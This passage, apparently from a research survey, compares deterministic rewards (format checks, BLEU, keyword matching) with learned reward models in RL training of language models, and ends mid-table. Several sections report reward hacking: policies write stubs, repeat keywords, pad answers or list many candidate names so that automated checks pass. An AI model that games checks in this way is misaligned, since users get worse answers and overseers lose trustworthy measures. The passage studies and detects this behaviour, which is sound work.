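The same experiment tested omission by rewarding the format alone. Over 100 steps of GRPO, the share of outputs with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, judged by the last number, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. When the reward was instead given for the right number anywhere in the output, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, but correct tagging fell from 0.390 to 0.062. These were single runs of a very small model, with 100 training problems and 50 test problems. They show that such a collapse can happen but give little evidence of how common it is.

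### Writing instructions that a program can check

In writing, instructions about form are the easiest to check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a test with 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. The instructions include word limits, required and forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, and a ban on commas. A response passes if it follows every such instruction in its prompt.

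Even these rules produce false negatives. If the prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks around it break the exact match. IFEval therefore also has a loose score. The program creates eight versions of each response, with and without the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and counts an instruction as followed if any version follows it. The loose score accepts the email but creates false positives, since a response that exceeds a word limit can pass once the program drops its first line. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strict version and 79.3% on the loose one, a difference that includes both corrected false negatives and new false positives.

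### Training on the checks

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, which tests 25 types of instruction. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that most models had overfitted to those types. For a second test, IFBench, they wrote 58 new types of instruction, such as using two statements for every question or never starting two consecutive words with the same letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

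They then wrote 29 more constraint types for training, separate from those in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's 25. Each training prompt was an ordinary request with one or more of these constraints attached, up to five or six in the best runs. The policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, and GRPO's reward for each response was a sum over the constraints it satisfied.

The main policy was an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model already trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, and its score on constraints about individual words rose from 7.0 to 48.1, so some of what it learned carried over to new rules. But models trained on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 sentences than models whose training had covered that range.

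The cost was in the answers themselves. On AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares answers to general requests with those of another model, the score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on maths, knowledge and reasoning tests changed by 2.3 points at most. Pyatkin and colleagues print an extreme example. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its price to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The model responded with the keywords in bold, over and over. (A policy that earns its reward by including an accepted name has a similar shortcut in listing names.)

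Training can lead a model to exploit a rule because it reinforces whichever outputs pass. Suppose a prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. The policy writes a full recipe 90% of the time and a one-line stub 10% of the time. Full recipes pass the check 2% of the time, and stubs pass 60% of the time. Then 1.8% of all outputs are full recipes that pass and 6% are stubs that pass, so stubs make up 77% of the outputs that training reinforces. Each round of training makes stubs more common, even though the rule detects repeated words correctly and doesn't measure length.

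Pyatkin and colleagues tried to offset this with a learned reward. A response that satisfied at least some of its constraints gained another point if a general preference model scored it above 7, roughly that model's average, and lost half a point otherwise.

| Tulu 3 8B policy | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
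| Constraint and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With the preference reward, the model recovered most of the lost answer quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The smaller gain may be partly due to the run's length, which was 1,100 steps compared with about 2,000 for their typical runs.

### Is worse writing the price of compliance?

Some constraints make good writing difficult, such as requiring each word of a summary to start with the next letter of the alphabet, but a model may also write a poor response when the constraint is easy. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three LLM judges gave its answer to one question an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, which any ordinary explanation could include, its whole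 response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4." IFBench counts that response as a success, but the judges gave it 2.00.

They also trained five policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint data. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Ratings fell by 2.05 points where a policy had failed the check before training and passed it afterward. They also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the policy had already passed before training, so the need to comply does not fully explain the loss of quality. No people rated these responses, but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to the judge model's preferences.

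Strengthening the KL penalty enough to preserve Qwen3-1.7B's answer quality left compliance almost unchanged, at 23.00% compared with 22.22% before training. Yoon and colleagues proposed a more specific check called CALIF, which uses the frozen copy of the policy to measure how likely the response would be if the prompt contained only the request. A stub of five numbers, for example, is a very unlikely answer to a question.

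Rewarding that likelihood directly created a new exploit. The policy produced long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens while quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets two limits for each prompt, using the likelihoods of two responses that the original policy wrote, one with the constraints and one without. A response that satisfies a constraint gets a small bonus if its likelihood is between the limits, and loses its whole reward if its likelihood is above the upper limit. Across the five policies, CALIF kept quality at 4.59 and raised compliance to 34.64%, but the gain in compliance was less than half the gain from the rules alone. CALIF needs no judge, but the likelihood comes from a trained network, so the combined reward is no longer deterministic.

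Developers also need to detect these exploits during training. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses trap instructions designed to elicit known shortcuts. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as an example. A model that copies the example passes the format check without writing a title. Other traps detect dummy list entries, copied section markers, and repeated letters or words that fill a quota. When the reward came only from format scripts, the share of traps in which the policy used the shortcut peaked at 65.7%.

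Adding an LLM judge that checked whether the response did what the user intended brought the rate down to 7.6%. A version without this check scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than the best version with it, so choosing by benchmark score alone would have favoured the model that cheated more. The traps aren't part of the reward, so the policy can't learn to evade them, but they detect only the shortcuts their designers thought of.

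### Checkable instructions in translation

Translation clients often also have formatting rules, such as how to write dates or units. *TOWER+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) turned such rules into rewards for the last training stage of its translation models. It defined 28 categories of formatting change, each with patterns that a program can search for. In one training example, the source text contains "January 10th, 2024" and the instruction is to convert dates to MM/DD/YYYY. The policy earns the reward if the date in its translation matches the pattern.

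The pattern checks only a few characters of the translation, and it could let errors through even there. For example, a pattern that tests only for two digits, two digits and four digits would accept 10/01/2024, which changes the date to October 1. To build the data, Rei and colleagues kept only examples for which another model had produced a translation that matched the pattern and scored at least 0.8 on CometKiwi. This made it likely that a good answer existed, but did not ensure that the policy would write one.

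This stage used GRPO and also included Tulu 3's maths problems and writing constraints. It brought the smallest gains of any stage in the recipe. IFEval scores improved, but translation quality, measured with XCOMET, did not. Even the IFEval gain was doubtful. Many of the Tulu 3 prompts were badly formatted, and removing these and other faulty examples left less than half the data. After this filtering, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse with GRPO than without it, and only the 2-billion-parameter model still improved.

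The result provides little evidence about whether the policy learned to format dates, because XCOMET isn't designed to check date formatting and the date rules were only one part of the mixture. It does suggest that rewarding small, checkable details won't improve the rest of a translation.

### Learning only from failures

In all of these examples, failing the check often proves a real fault, even though passing it proves little. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026), Xu, He and colleagues proposed using only the failures. They measured the problem on programming tasks that each came with a few public tests. A program that fails one of these tests is certainly wrong. But between 21% and 65% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed were also wrong, depending on the collection of tasks, and GRPO would reinforce these wrong programs too.

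Their method, NOPO, lowers the probability of outputs that fail and gives no direct reward to those that pass. If $c$ of the $G$ outputs in a group pass, the loss to minimise is

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,\text{fails}}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta_i}\big),\qquad \Delta_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The sum makes each failed output less likely, and this effect weakens as the output becomes rarer than it was under the frozen copy. With $\beta=1$, the effect on an output that is a tenth as likely as it was under the frozen copy is only 18% of its original strength. A failure shows what to avoid but not what to write instead, so the factor $c/G$, the fraction of outputs that pass, reduces the effect when few outputs pass. When 4 of 16 pass, the factor is 0.25. When none pass, it is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

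The benefit depends on how many attempts the model gets. The table shows the percentage of competition programming problems in the CodeContests dataset that Qwen3-4B solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.04 | 37.23 | 26.87 |
| 16 | 41.18 | 43.75 | 50.47 |
| 512 | 51.05 | 48.54 | 66.95 |

NOPO keeps a wider range of solutions, while GRPO is much better at getting the answer right the first time. Xu and colleagues tested NOPO only on code, logic and maths. Someone who asks for a letter usually wants one good letter, and choosing the best of 16 drafts would require a scorer that can identify it.

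The method also requires that a failed check reliably indicate a bad response. That holds for a word limit the user set, but not for a keyword rule that rejects "Please return my money". The method would not remove the incentive to write stubs either. In the tiramisu example, 98% of full recipes fail the check but only 40% of stubs do, so a policy that learned only from failures would still move away from full recipes faster than from stubs.

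## Can a reference answer replace a reward model in general instruction following?

Word limits and keyword checks cover only small parts of an answer. A reference answer lets a program score the whole text, so Chang and colleagues revived BLEU as a reward, despite its early failures in translation and summarization. They called the method BLEUBERI.

### BLEU against the votes of chat users

Chang and colleagues ran their first test on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They had five language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write references for 889 of these questions. They then scored both answers to each question with BLEU and checked whether the user had chosen the higher-scoring one.

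BLEU matched the vote 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time, so length alone doesn't explain BLEU's result. The paper gives two figures for a reward model with 27 billion parameters, 75.6% and 77.6%. Each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the reward model may have a small real advantage.

One prompt from the test suggests how word matching can track quality. The model must judge whether some financial advice is fraudulent and answer with a JSON object containing two named fields. An answer in that format scored 8.7 out of 100, while one that made the same judgement in ordinary prose scored 2.7. Both scores are low because two writers rarely choose the same words, but GRPO uses only the difference between them.

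The reference's length also matters. Neither BLEU's precision nor its brevity penalty predicted votes well alone. Together they favour answers about as long as the reference. A 335-word answer gets no brevity penalty against a 300-word reference, but against a 670-word reference the penalty multiplies its score by $e^{1-670/335}\approx0.37$. These lengths are realistic, since Claude's references for the training prompts averaged about 300 tokens and Gemini's about 670.

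Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with references from different sources. The scores are averages over four benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source of references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 dataset (about half from collections of human-written answers) | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
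| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| No training | 34.3 |

Gemini had the highest Chatbot Arena rank of these models, yet its references were almost useless. The most likely reason is their length, since the policy could write at most 512 tokens and could rarely match them. References from a small Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between how well each model's references predicted votes and how well the policy trained on them did. With only five models, this is very weak evidence, though they call the correlation moderately strong.

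### Training on 5,000 hard prompts

For the main experiment, they took 50,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 dataset and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then ran GRPO with eight answers per prompt, using either BLEU or an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. For comparison, they trained models to imitate the references. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers on all four benchmarks.

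| Starting model | Before | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, 1,250 steps | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU produced 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, which had already received some imitation training, BLEU produced a slightly larger gain than the reward model. These results are surprisingly good for a metric that only counts matching word sequences. They support the claim that the two rewards are comparable, but not that they are equal.

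The imitation results are a bigger problem for BLEUBERI. One pass of imitation training on the references beat training with the BLEU reward on Llama, and 1,250 steps of imitation, the same number as GRPO, beat it on both Qwen models. Anyone with a reference for every prompt could have trained on the references directly. Chang and colleagues rightly note that no comparison of GRPO and imitation is entirely fair, since the two methods use their steps differently.

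A random reward gave Qwen2.5-7B no meaningful gain and made the 3B model worse, which rules out the improvement having come only from strengthening the model's existing habits. GRPO did strengthen the habit of opening with "Certainly!", which began 27% of the 7B model's answers and 52% of the 3B model's after BLEU training, but under 1% of the references. Training with the reward model produced a similar habit with "Sure!".

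BLEU's effectiveness as a reward also depended heavily on the training prompts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on 1,000 hard prompts, 40.7 after training on 1,000 random ones, and 33.4 after training on 1,000 easy ones, which was slightly below its score before training. On easy prompts the model's answers already resemble the references, so the remaining differences in BLEU may have little to do with quality.

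### Readers, facts and speed

Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the BLEU version should score above 50% even if the two models are equally good. The first annotator probably saw an advantage for BLEU, while the second's result is consistent with either equality or a slight disadvantage. Where both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34.

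BLEU did better on factual accuracy, as measured by VeriScore, which automatically extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. On three sets of questions, search results supported more of the claims from the BLEU version than from the reward-model version (63.9% vs. 56.0%, 84.9% vs. 81.6%, and 49.4% vs. 45.0%). The largest gap came on questions where the BLEU version wrote about half as much, so some of that gap may reflect caution. A plausible explanation for the rest is that a reference contains the right names and dates, whereas this reward model was given only the prompt and the answer.

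VeriScore measures support for individual claims, so it can miss a wrong answer. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU version named Kane Tanaka and described her as still alive in October 2023. VeriScore marked that statement as unsupported but accepted the claim that she was the world's oldest living person. It also credited several remarks about the wars and inventions of her lifetime.

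BLEU works poorly for mathematics, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a 100-word solution matches the reference except for a wrong number at the end. Its four precisions are 99/100, 98/99, 97/98 and 96/97, so its BLEU score is $0.96^{1/4}\approx0.99$. A correct solution that used another method would score far lower.

BLEU's most obvious advantage is speed. The version used in training scored an answer about eight times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and a faster implementation was 49 times as fast. But most of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating text. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a full training step took only about 8% longer with a reward model than with BLEU. The memory savings may matter more, since BLEU doesn't require a second large model.

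### Larger gaps in other experiments

Jiang and colleagues also used BLEU as a baseline for their own method, RLVRR. They trained each model on the same 10,000 prompts, with references from GPT-4o-mini, and averaged three runs. The scores below are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
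| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Imitation of the references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Here BLEU trailed the reward model by about five points on every model, and it made Llama slightly worse. The most likely reason is that the prompts were a random sample. In Chang and colleagues' tests, BLEU scored almost five points lower with random prompts than with hard ones. The reward model was also newer and led a major benchmark for reward models, and the team had little reason to tune BLEU, because it was a rival to their own method.

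In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested the released BLEUBERI models on three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark. The Llama version averaged 11.6 and the Qwen version 19.7. Their own models, trained from the same base models but with a reward model, averaged 19.3 for Llama and 30.3 for Qwen. When also trained to reason before answering, they averaged 24.0 and 35.3. These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores, because the paper's printed average for the Qwen model that reasons doesn't match its scores. The BLEU-trained Qwen model scored higher on one benchmark, ArenaHard v2, with 12.8, while the Qwen models trained with a reward model scored 8.8 without reasoning and 10.8 with it.

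The teams used different prompts and training settings, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. The evaluations also differed widely. On WildBench, where scores run from −100 to 100, Bhaskar and colleagues scored the BLEU-trained Qwen model at −6.5, while Chang and colleagues' own score for it converts to about +31. Still, the reward model did better in both outside tests, so BLEU probably needs carefully chosen prompts and references to come close to it.

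### RLVRR: matching selected words

BLEU gives as much credit for matching "of the" as for matching a name. Reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR) is designed to reward matches only on important content. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that a good answer to each prompt must cover, then picks keywords for each point from the reference. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference text.

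During training, a program finds these keywords in the policy's answer and in the reference, keeping their order and any repetitions. It compares the two lists by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the idea behind ROUGE-L. With $K_z^m$ for the reference's keywords on point $m$ and $K_y^m$ for the answer's, the content reward over $M$ points is

$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{length of LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|,\,|K_y^m|)}$$

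One question in the team's evaluation is whether Facebook changed its name. The example below assumes one key point, with the keywords "Facebook", "Meta Platforms" and "October 2021" in that order, and uses invented answers.

| Answer | Share of keywords present | Content reward |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook became Meta Platforms in October 2021. | 1 | 1 |
| In October 2021, Facebook became Meta Platforms. | 1 | 0.67 |
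| Facebook did not become Meta Platforms in October 2021. | 1 | 1 |
| Facebook Meta Platforms October 2021 Facebook Meta Platforms October 2021 | 1 | 0.50 |

The formula halves the reward for repeating the list, which simple keyword counting would not do. But it penalises a harmless change of order and gives full reward to a false statement. Jiang and colleagues allow for different wordings by using three references per prompt and taking the best match for each key point.

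The final reward gives equal weight to content and style. To score style, GPT-4o-mini writes three to six short Python functions for each prompt and gives each one a weight. The functions check the response for features of the reference, such as its approximate length, number of paragraphs or use of bullet points.

The reward needs a language model only before training, at an estimated cost of $21.36 for 10,000 prompts. During training, it consists of string matching and small programs, which make each step 0.71% longer than a random reward would. The reward has no trained parameters at that stage, but it still depends on a language model, which chose the keywords and wrote the style checks.

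### What made RLVRR work

RLVRR beat the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points when training started from the models in the table above. Some of that lead doesn't depend on an LLM judge, because a program scores one of the five benchmarks, IFEval. On Qwen2.5-3B, the IFEval score rose from 22.0 to 37.7 with RLVRR and to 32.8 with the reward model.

Jiang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the reward on Qwen2.5-3B.

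| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords chosen without listing key points first | 30.2 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present instead of LCS | 17.8 |

Counting keywords without regard to order or repetition did more harm than removing the content reward. The policy wrote very long answers to fit in as many keywords as possible. A separate experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, which added a modest bonus to a reward model's score whenever an answer contained "absolutely", suggests how quickly a policy can learn such a trick. Within 100 steps, the share of answers containing the word rose from 3% to 95%.

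With random keywords, RLVRR still scored 27.0, well above BLEU's 23.8, so the language model's choice of keywords explains only part of RLVRR's advantage over BLEU. The style checks and the protection against repetition probably explain much of the rest. Removing the style checks lowered the score by 2.8 points, more than RLVRR's lead over the reward model. Matching the length and layout of GPT-4o-mini's answers therefore raised scores considerably, at least when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, as it was for most of the benchmarks.

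A reward for matching references could also make a policy's answers too alike. To test this, the team sampled five answers per prompt and measured their overlap using Self-BLEU, on which lower scores mean more variety. The policy trained with RLVRR scored 24.0, the one trained with the reward model 23.9, and Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model 23.7, so RLVRR caused no visible loss of variety in wording. However, five stories with the same plot can still get a low Self-BLEU score if they are worded differently.

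RLVRR also did nearly as well as checking the final answer in maths, where BLEU is weak. Training Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems raised its average on six maths tests from 46.1 to 51.1 with RLVRR and to 51.9 with final-answer checking. RLVRR's keywords can include the final number from a worked solution, which then counts for much more than it would as one word in a hundred.

### PrefBERT: a learned scorer that reads the reference

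BLEU is a fixed formula that compares an answer with a reference, while a reward model is learned and generally doesn't use a reference, so comparisons between them change two things at once. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, separated these two differences with PrefBERT, a learned scorer that also uses the reference. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the reward model in their experiment. They trained it on 19,000 rated answers to predict each answer's quality, from 1 to 5, given the answer and the reference.

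Researchers used PrefBERT and three other scorers as GRPO rewards for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them.

| Reward | Sees a reference | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | yes | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
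| BERTScore | yes | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | yes | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | no | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

The policy trained with the reward model learned to write answers as long as the limit allowed. GPT-4 rated it as highly as PrefBERT's policy, but the human raters disliked its long answers and scored it below the untrained model. GPT-4 and the reward model shared a bias toward long answers that the human raters did not have.

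According to GPT-4, ROUGE-L made the model worse and PrefBERT made it much better, although both used the same references. The human ratings show a smaller difference and are less reliable. PrefBERT's overall rating (3.36) is lower than its rating on each of the three component datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft by Liang, Li and colleagues, illustrates the case for PrefBERT with a prompt asking for a 66-word text supporting a petition to save a television series. A person rated a 58-word answer 4 and a 688-word answer 1. PrefBERT scored them 0.82 and 0.45, and ROUGE-L scored them 0.08 and 0.06. ROUGE-L ranked the answers correctly, although Liang and colleagues conclude that it can't distinguish them. In a GRPO group of two, its scores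 would have produced the same advantages as PrefBERT's. BERTScore and the reward model both scored the 688-word answer higher.

The references probably explain more of ROUGE-L's failure. They came from Reddit, web documents and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Training the 3B model to imitate them lowered its GPT-4 rating from 3.59 to 2.59, which suggests that many were worse than what the model already wrote. Unlike an overlap metric, PrefBERT can also reward general signs of quality that it learned from the ratings it was trained on. With Chang and colleagues' better references, policies trained on BERTScore, a learned comparison, did no better than those trained on BLEU, and both averaged 44.2.

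The choice of overlap metric may also have affected the results. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared three overlap metrics, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, as rewards for answering questions about recorded speech. Training with one metric as the reward generally gave the best score on that metric but weaker scores on the others. The BLEU reward gave the best average score.

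*Shaping Explanations* (2025) gives another comparison in which both kinds of scorer use a reference. It trained policies to write explanations, and three LLM judges compared the results in pairs. The untrained model had an Elo rating of 1,467, a policy trained on ROUGE had 1,507, and one trained on a small model's measure of similarity in meaning had 1,554. The ROUGE policy gained a little under half as much as the other policy, which would be expected to beat it in about 57% of comparisons.

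### Whose preferences are in the reference?

One objection to both BLEUBERI and RLVRR is that their rewards, though calculated deterministically, still depend on a learned model's answers. Models such as GPT-4o-mini were trained partly on human preferences, so their answers reflect what some reward model scored highly, including its biases toward certain lengths and layouts. A policy trained to match those answers may acquire the same biases.

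This can also distort the evaluation. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write 30,000 training answers. They trained smaller "student" models on each set, and the same three models then judged the students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. The leakage score is the average of this excess and the corresponding one for Gemini and its own student.

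| Pair of writers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large for both pairs that included Gemini and close to zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't prove that both judges are neutral, because a preference they share cancels out of the formula. Li and colleagues also found more leakage with smaller student models and with a larger share of synthetic data. The main experiments trained the students by imitation, so they don't show how much leakage a reward such as BLEU would cause.

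The risk still applies to RLVRR, because GPT-4o-mini wrote its references and style checks and GPT-4.1-mini judged most of the results. When Jiang and colleagues had Llama3-70B write the references and checks instead, RLVRR's average on Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.1 to 28.9, almost eliminating its lead over the reward model, which uses no references and had scored 28.8. Imitation training lost about two points from the same change. Since leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was negligible, weaker references are a more likely cause than a biased judge. Either way, RLVRR's advantage over the reward model depended on which model wrote the references and checks.

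Chang and colleagues' results are less vulnerable. Their judge was an OpenAI model, but references from OpenAI's o4-mini led to scores only half a point higher than references from Claude did. The Tulu 3 references, many of them written by people, worked best. The method therefore doesn't depend entirely on another model's preferences.

A reward based on a reference answer is also harder to exploit than a reward model used during training. The text that a reward model scores highest may be nonsense, but the text that BLEU scores highest against a single reference is practically the reference itself. Hard optimisation therefore leads toward copying the reference, including any errors and mannerisms, rather than toward gibberish. RLVRR offers less protection, because an answer can contain the right keywords in the right order and still be false.

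Human-written references would remove the dependence on other models' preferences, but they cost far more, and PrefBERT's Reddit answers show that they aren't always good. A direct test would be to train the same policy separately on human and synthetic references of similar length and accuracy, then have people judge the results.

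## What happened when both rewards were tried on the same translation task?

Translation has established deterministic and learned scorers, so researchers can compare them by changing the reward while keeping the policy and training data the same. Zhou and colleagues did this in April 2026 for translating the names of books, films, foods and places.

### A name check against COMET

Their deterministic reward, which they call EA-RLVR (entity-anchored RLVR), is the name match from the Great Ming Code example. With the two gates and the match $m$ each worth 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is

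$$R=g_{\text{format}}\times g_{\text{length}}\times(0.2+m)$$

To test a learned reward, Zhou and colleagues replaced the name match with COMET and kept the rest of the setup. Both policies started from Qwen3-8B. The sentences came from XC-Translate, a benchmark for translating culturally specific names from English into ten languages, with 7,278 examples for training and 49,606 for testing. No name appears in both sets. They also measured XCOMET on WMT24++, a collection of general texts.

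| Reward | Translations with an accepted name | XCOMET on general texts |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.19% | 74.46 |
| Name match | 29.25% | 75.71 |
| COMET | 18.94% | 78.32 |

Each reward produced the better result on the measure most similar to it. The name test uses the same string match as the deterministic reward, so it misses the same errors. A translation that includes two candidate names passes if either one is right, and the length gate is loose enough to allow a second name. XCOMET is closely related to COMET, so metric interference probably inflated the COMET policy's gain of 3.86 points.

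Each policy's result on the measure less related to its reward is more informative. The name-match policy gained 1.25 points on XCOMET, which was not part of its reward, and improved in all ten languages. Training on the reference translations of the same sentences by imitation gained only 0.11. The COMET policy's name accuracy fell by 1.25 percentage points. The choice of test sentences causes an error of only about 0.2 points on a test of this size, so the fall is probably real for this policy, but another training run might give a different result.

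Training with COMET alone did not teach this policy the right names. Zhou and colleagues call this result a "fluency trap" and conclude that verifiable constraints are indispensable for translating names, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. If a wrong but plausible name hardly affects COMET's score, differences in phrasing can easily determine which outputs training reinforces. The name-match reward doesn't depend on phrasing. But the results don't show that the name-match policy translates better in general. The COMET policy scored 2.61 points higher on XCOMET, and human raters would have to judge how much of that lead reflects better translation.

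### What the rule taught

The rule can't have worked by making the policy memorise names, because the test names were all new. Imitation training, which shows the model the correct names, left accuracy at 20.06%. Prompting the untrained model to identify the names and think about their translations raised it to 21.94%, much less than the rule did.

Zhou and colleagues then let the untrained model try each sentence up to 128 times and counted a success if any attempt contained an accepted name. With that many attempts, it matched the trained policy in most languages and sometimes outperformed it. The training had therefore mostly made the model more likely to produce names it already knew. This fits Choshen and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning works best on words a model already ranks fairly high. It also means that the model can't learn a name it has never seen from the rule.

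The gains varied with the type of name. For the larger Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 30.15% to 49.99% on musical works but only from 8.82% to 10.58% on book series. Its overall accuracy was 31.87%, slightly higher than Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training. It still failed on about two sentences in three, though some of the names counted as wrong may be good ones missing from Wikidata.

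What the policy learned also seems to carry over between languages. After training only on Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Chinese, its average accuracy on the other five languages rose from 25.92% to 33.19%. Training only on those other five raised accuracy on the first group from 14.46% to 20.74%. However, accuracy on the training languages was 43.69% in the first experiment and 53.05% in the second, compared with 23.80% and 34.70% for the same languages in the main experiment. The most likely reason is that these runs used much more data, which may have included some of the tested names in other languages. If so, they are weaker evidence of a general skill.

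Training with the rule lowered the XCOMET score of a model that did not reason before translating. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The version that answers directly levelled off at about 21% on names, and its XCOMET score fell from 89.11 to 88.46. The version that reasons first reached about 26% on names, and its XCOMET score rose from 90.36 to 90.67. The XCOMET comparison covers only 68 to 260 of the 960 sentences per language, because the untrained reasoning model often failed to finish its reasoning and produced no translation for the rest.

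That problem suggests another possible source of the gains on general text. Training quickly taught the reasoning model to keep its reasoning short enough to finish, which helps with any translation and is unrelated to names. A control trained on the gates alone would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

The gates were essential. Zhou and colleagues trained one policy without the length gate and another with no length gate and a looser format check, and both policies' outputs grew out of control. When asked to translate "Sunday Cont." into Traditional Chinese, a policy without the length gate listed possible titles endlessly. A longer list is more likely to contain an accepted name. Both policies earned higher rewards than the properly gated one. The policy with the loosest rules earned the most and collapsed first, so choosing by reward alone would have selected the worst policy.

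### BLEU against CometKiwi

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared three rewards that score the whole translation rather than only the names in it: the overlap metric BLEU, the learned metric CometKiwi, and the sum of the two. They trained Qwen2.5 base models, which had no instruction tuning, on 13,130 sentence pairs between English and Chinese. They used GRPO with eight outputs per sentence and no KL penalty. An output in the wrong format got a reward of −3, and any other output got 1 plus its metric score. The results below are for English to Chinese.

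| Reward | 3B: BLEU | 3B: CometKiwi | 3B: XCOMET | 7B: BLEU | 7B: CometKiwi | 7B: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
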